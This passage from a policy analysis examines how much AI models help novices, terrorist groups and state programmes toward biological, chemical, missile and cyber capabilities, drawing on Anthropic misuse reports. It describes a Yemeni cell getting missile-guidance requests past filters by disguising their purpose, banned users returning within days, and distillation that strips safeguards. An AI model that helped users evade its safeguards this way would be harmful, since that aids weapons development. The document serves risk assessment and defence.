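There are two reasons for this order. Anthropic acted on results from written tests, without waiting for a novice to succeed in a laboratory. Its upper threshold also concerns new weapons rather than known ones. The argument is therefore strong against a developer that demands proof of novice success, but weaker against one that acts when it can't rule out that success. Acting early on the risk from novices also gives some protection against experts, because filters that block dangerous requests apply to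 scientists too, unless the developer exempts them.

Once a developer treats the lower threshold as crossed, more trials with novices will rarely change its decision. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already does this for several models. The open question is whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, and the review urges the company to run more tests with people. Novice trials still help estimate how much risk the model adds, because novices vastly outnumber scientists.

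### One model, different verdicts

Claude Opus 4 is a good model for comparing verdicts because researchers have tested it with several kinds of people. The last row of the table uses an invented threshold.

| Result | Threshold | Verdict from this result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novices in a laboratory, with Opus 4 and other models: no significant gain in core tasks | Anthropic's lower threshold | No clear sign that the model reaches it |
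| Planning trial, participants' training unclear: much better plans | Anthropic's lower threshold | Can't rule out that the model reaches it |
| PhD biologists writing a protocol for a known virus: 1.82 times the score | Help to state programmes, Anthropic's upper threshold at the time | Not reached |
| The same result for PhD biologists | Invented: raises trained scientists' scores on a known weapon by half | Reached |

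Opus 4 looks much more helpful when judged by the PhD biologists' result than by the novices' laboratory result. Yet the biologists' larger gain received a milder verdict and would not have led to stronger safeguards under Anthropic's policy, because the company judged it against a threshold written for a far more capable actor.

The invented threshold gives the opposite verdict, but it also has a weakness. The biologists' protocols still averaged more than eight critical failures, so a rule based on scores would have classed Opus 4 as dangerous even though its users were far from a working protocol. Even Mythos Preview would not have met a rule based on workable protocols. A developer that wants to use expert trials as an early warning has to decide in advance how few critical failures would count as dangerous, and keep to that number when a new model reaches it.

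## Judging help to terrorist groups and state programmes

No uplift trial can recruit a state programme. Governments with secret weapons programmes deny having them, and there are too few such governments to divide into groups with and without AI. According to the American think tank CNAS (2024), the US State Department is concerned about the possible biological weapons capabilities of four countries: North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

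Using stand-ins for these adversaries doesn't solve the problem. A few scientists can represent a lone attacker, but on RAND's scale a state's top-priority cyber operations involve 1,000 people. A government that built a faithful imitation of a biological weapons programme would also come close to breaking the treaty that bans such weapons. Terrorist groups are a little easier to imitate, because volunteers can reproduce their planning, though not their fear of informers.

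### What to measure instead of success

Even if a state programme would probably succeed without AI, AI can still save it time or staff, help it stay secret or give it an entirely new ability. Researchers can test some of these gains by having professionals do parts of the work. Records of real use can add examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports on people the company caught misusing its models. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of related military tasks.

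| Possible gain | What researchers could measure | Example from Anthropic's two publications |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours that professionals need for a task, with and without AI | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for virus research in about an hour |
| Staff and cost | The smallest team that can finish the task | A weapons cell in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers |
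| New abilities | Whether ordinary staff with AI can do what only specialists could do before | Claude Mythos Preview located photographs to within a median of 37 km; top players of a geography game manage 151 km on a similar task |
| Secrecy | How many people and suppliers have to know about the work | A Moscow procurement manager had Claude write orders that concealed who would use the goods |

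Time savings on single tasks can give an exaggerated idea of what a whole programme would gain. Suppose a programme would take T months, AI speeds up some of the tasks by a factor of s, and those tasks fill a share f of the timetable. If the tasks follow one another, then:

Time with AI = T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

A five-year programme in which AI does 40% of the work four times as fast would take 42 months instead of 60. If AI did only 10% of the work four times as fast, the programme would still take more than 55 months. To halve the timetable, AI would have to speed up tasks that fill more than half of it. A study with professional stand-ins can estimate the speed-up, s, but estimates of the share of work affected, f, have to come from people who know how such programmes run, and many of them work for governments.

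Secrecy is harder to measure and may matter more to a state that has signed the treaty. Ken Alibek, one of the Soviet programme's leaders, defected to the United States in 1992. A programme that needed half as many people would have fewer potential defectors. But a state that relies on a foreign company's model exposes its work to that company, so it would gain more secrecy by running a model itself.

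### The case against testing only for a lone virus terrorist

Few published tests try to measure how much AI helps terrorist groups or state programmes. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect terrorist groups and states. Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank.

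They also argue that a test about pandemic viruses can't show whether a model would help with a chemical weapon, an explosive or a biological agent that doesn't spread, because the technical steps are different. The evidence supports this, since Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but failed with bacteria, and Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for the other three types.

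Their claim that smaller attacks are more probable also fits the POICN record, in which attackers used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones. But few of those chemical attacks caused 100 or more casualties, whereas in Righetti's model, epidemics caused by lone attackers kill an expected 2,000 people a year even without AI help. A developer that wants to prevent the most deaths could therefore reasonably test for pandemic viruses first, though it would be harder to justify testing for nothing else.

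Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", though they give no example of an attacker who moved from one to the other. Even so, a company that filtered only for pandemic viruses would miss requests that should concern it.

In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies extends the complaint to guns and bombs. ISIS has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters, and a study found that the Nigerian group Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. Brobst argues that many terrorist attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and that AI can help with both.

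The gap has narrowed somewhat since Hersman and Nelson wrote in February. Gupta and colleagues published tests of all four CBRN types in July, and Anthropic has launched filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. States are still the hardest case, partly because companies lack classified intelligence about who wants which weapon and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson therefore want partnerships in which people with security clearances can see both the intelligence and the user data.

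### Who wants these weapons

Mauroni replied that nobody names the states or groups that both want chemical or biological weapons and would use AI to develop them. Mauroni's challenge about terrorist groups with such ambitions was "Name one." Mauroni also asked why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want an AI-designed organism when known agents would suffice. A known agent might be harder to trace to its user, because it could look natural.

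Mauroni also relies on a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, which lists five steps an attacker has to get right, from obtaining a suitable strain to dispersing it. Mauroni grants that an AI model might help with the middle three but thinks the first and last would remain large obstacles. This is a good reason to distrust trials that cover only the middle steps. The argument applies less to states, which can use their own strain collections and engineers for the first and last steps.

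Mauroni's doubt seems right for most terrorist groups. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, describes them as conservative organisations that prefer reliable methods because failure can destroy them. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even a group as violent as ISIS would not want an epidemic to kill its own supporters.

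Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for cults and for individuals who want mass death for its own sake. For biology, "terrorist group" should therefore mean a small organisation like Aum rather than the large groups that carry out most attacks. Those larger groups may gain more from AI in propaganda, recruitment and fraud. An uplift trial would miss these gains, which could lead more people to attempt attacks without making any one attempt more likely to succeed.

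Mauroni's argument about states is weaker, because it mainly concerns new weapons. A state satisfied with a known agent might still want to produce it faster, with fewer people and less chance of discovery. It might also want the weapon without planning to use it soon. CNAS thinks large biological attacks by states are unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. But a programme can also cause deaths by accident, as happened with the leak at Sverdlovsk.

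### Five cases of worrying biology

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Claude's help | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Editing later research papers | Blocked the original grant application |
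| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application | Allowed it, partly because the study aimed to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, with drug development as the stated goal | Building the catalogue and software to design new molecules | Mostly allowed it |
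| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic says it designed its biological filter to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In effect, it chose novices as its reference actor. The two toxin projects involved trained scientists and new compounds, so the filter worked as intended when it let most of that work through.

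The report establishes very little about intent, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, points out in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that all the pathogens are existing public health threats and that armies fund research on infectious disease to protect their own troops. He concludes that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

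The scientists, or the resellers who served them, hid their locations. This could indicate a secret programme, but it could equally mean that the scientists wanted the best research tools and lived in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell them. Anthropic suggests that sophisticated actors conceal their aims, so an openly stated wish to do harm often points to an amateur. This is plausible, but relying on it is risky because it could make any innocent-looking project seem more suspicious.

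Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases alone would give a skewed picture, because the company chose them for being notable.

Uplift is no easier to establish, because there is no comparison group to show what the scientists would have achieved on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mainly clerical. The one-hour grant application probably saved its author days or weeks, but that brings a weapon closer only if writing was delaying the work. The cases do show that scientists at state-linked institutions want American models enough to break the rules to get them.

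### Missiles in Yemen

Anthropic's evidence from Yemen is much clearer about intent. A cell in the country's north used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and worked on two missile programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic does not name the group, but The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, infers from the context that the users belonged to the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia.

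The cell managed several copies of Claude at once like a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the cell disguised what the software was for.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. The users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, so Claude seems to have reduced the number of engineers they needed more than it taught them how to build a rocket. It is unknown how many engineers they would otherwise have needed or whether they could have found them.

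This case partly answers Mauroni's challenge, since a specific armed group turned to AI for help developing weapons. But the group wanted missiles, which it could aim at an enemy, and there is no sign in this case that it wanted biological or chemical weapons.

The usual labels also fit this case poorly. If the users were Houthis, they belonged to a militia that governs territory and has a state sponsor. In another of Anthropic's cases, a team in Russia used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic judged them to be freelancers rather than a state body, although they claimed to have defence ministry funding. An analyst could defend classing either set of users as a group or as part of a state effort, and the choice would affect the baseline.

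### MI5's warning

Intelligence agencies can obtain evidence that is not available from trials or AI companies. In an annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, head of the British domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). He also said that the feared outcome had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

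McCallum was more definite about other threats, saying AI was "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes a warning about terrorists who want to use AI for reconnaissance and to improve their attacks. *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that another British spy chief told the world in December to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead".

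A warning can't replace a measurement, because outsiders can't examine the intelligence behind it. MI5 may be better able to produce measurements in future, because this year it launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on AISI and other agencies. The centre brings together some of the knowledge that Hersman and Nelson want to combine, although it doesn't by itself give the government the companies' data on their users.

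### Cyberattacks, where attackers are easier to observe

An AI company can watch real cyberattackers at work. Because the attack takes place on computers, the company may see the planning, the break-in and the theft in the same set of conversations. With a biological weapon, it would see the planning and perhaps some data analysis, but not the laboratory work.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Humans chose the goals and directed the final removal of data, but Claude did much of the work in between and selected the next steps. The group used about as many different techniques as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rates as medium risk, but it stood out for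 the software it built around Claude, which let the model link many stages of an attack without further instructions.

Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated worked this way. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations with largely automated tools. AI agents did nearly all the work when criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

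If that is right, the help that a state got in 2025 had reached criminals and lone hackers by 2026. A study that measured uplift only for state hackers would have been accurate about them but missed how quickly other attackers could catch up.

Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each one a risk score out of 100, based on the attacker, the model's ability to help and the possible impact. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The share of attackers with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

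This is the best public evidence on AI help by level of attacker, but the score does not measure uplift, because it has no baseline and mixes the model's contribution with the attacker's intentions and the damage done. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which is difficult when Claude is doing part of the work. Attackers who used other models, or whom Anthropic never caught, are missing, and the best state hackers are probably among them.

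The weak correlation matches the simulations in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Together they make it hard to justify choosing a cyber adversary by skill alone, though neither is conclusive.

Investigators could better measure how much AI helps a hacking group by comparing its victims per month, or its time from break-in to theft, before and after it began using AI. Anthropic describes one attack in which criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. To tell how much of that speed came from AI, investigators would need to know how long the group's attacks took before it used AI.

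### Whether a state needs the developer's model

A common argument for ignoring states is that they can build their own models or download someone else's. One of Anthropic's Chinese cases fits this argument, since a military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

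If a state can use another model, a developer's safeguards can deny it only the difference in capability between that model and the developer's. That difference varies widely by task. Anthropic compared its models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Simulated or online task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a simulated drone to a vehicle, success rate | 20% | 1.6% |
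| Locating photographs, median error | 37 km | 385 km |
| Locating people from what they post online, median error | 20 km | 26 km |

A state that could use only Kimi K3 would lose a lot on the first two tasks and very little on the third. These tests don't cover biology. A similar comparison there would show how much help a developer could withhold from a state through safeguards.

The gap may not last long. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of using fake accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It counted more than 151 million exchanges of this kind from Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's experiments, copying a model's general reasoning could also pass on dangerous abilities in biology, even when few of the copied answers were about biology. The copied models don't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a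 commercial interest in stopping this copying, but the concern is reasonable.

Real users' behaviour complicates the argument. State-linked scientists went to a lot of trouble to reach Claude, so they evidently saw some advantage in it. However, the bird flu researcher spent weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest models after the filters blocked the better ones, which suggests that convenience matters too. Safeguards can probably delay a state, which has some value, but relying on them to stop a determined government would be unwise.

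### Matching safeguards to actors

In August 2026 RAND proposed nine layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. The layers include managing access to information, restricting materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that models had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

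ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes RAND's six attacker profiles, which range from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with science close to America's. Defenders may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. They mostly can't stop a state this way, but a state has more to lose and is easier to deter.

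The table applies the same reasoning to the safeguards that AI companies and governments can use.

| Safeguard | Lone novice | Terrorist group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Strong, unless the person turns to an open-weight model | Partial; the Yemeni cell got some requests through | Weak; its scientists can switch models |
| Account bans | Strong if they come early | A delay, and a lead for the authorities | A short delay, and some intelligence |
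| Checks on who the user is | Strong | Depends on whether it has a convincing front | Weak if a genuine institute applies |
| Protection of model weights | Little direct effect, since a novice couldn't steal them | Matters if a thief sells or publishes them | The main technical barrier to getting the best models |
| Control of materials | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Deterrence | Weak against someone ready to die | Weak against ideological groups | The main protection |

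Refusals and account bans work best against novices, the group most uplift trials study. Their effect on better organised users can be brief. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The Yemeni cell lost its accounts but had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. Bans may still be worthwhile because the investigations behind them give governments information they would otherwise lack.

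Model weights need protection mainly from states, because few others could steal them from a well-defended company. A thief could remove the model's refusals and run it without any monitoring. Uplift to a state programme is therefore a better guide than uplift to novices to how much a developer should spend on security. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses this protection and most of the other safeguards it controls.

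Deterrence is a job for governments, and it depends on whether they can work out who was responsible for an attack. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Mauroni expects that a mass-casualty attack would leave other evidence, which seems likely, though less so for a small attack. States that arm groups also have reasons for restraint. According to CSIS, they usually prefer limited, deniable operations, and they may hesitate to give a group AI systems that could lead to abilities they don't want it to have.

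The hardest actor to stop may be a rich group with an apocalyptic ideology, such as Aum. Such a group is difficult to block because, like a state, it has money, and difficult to deter because of its beliefs.
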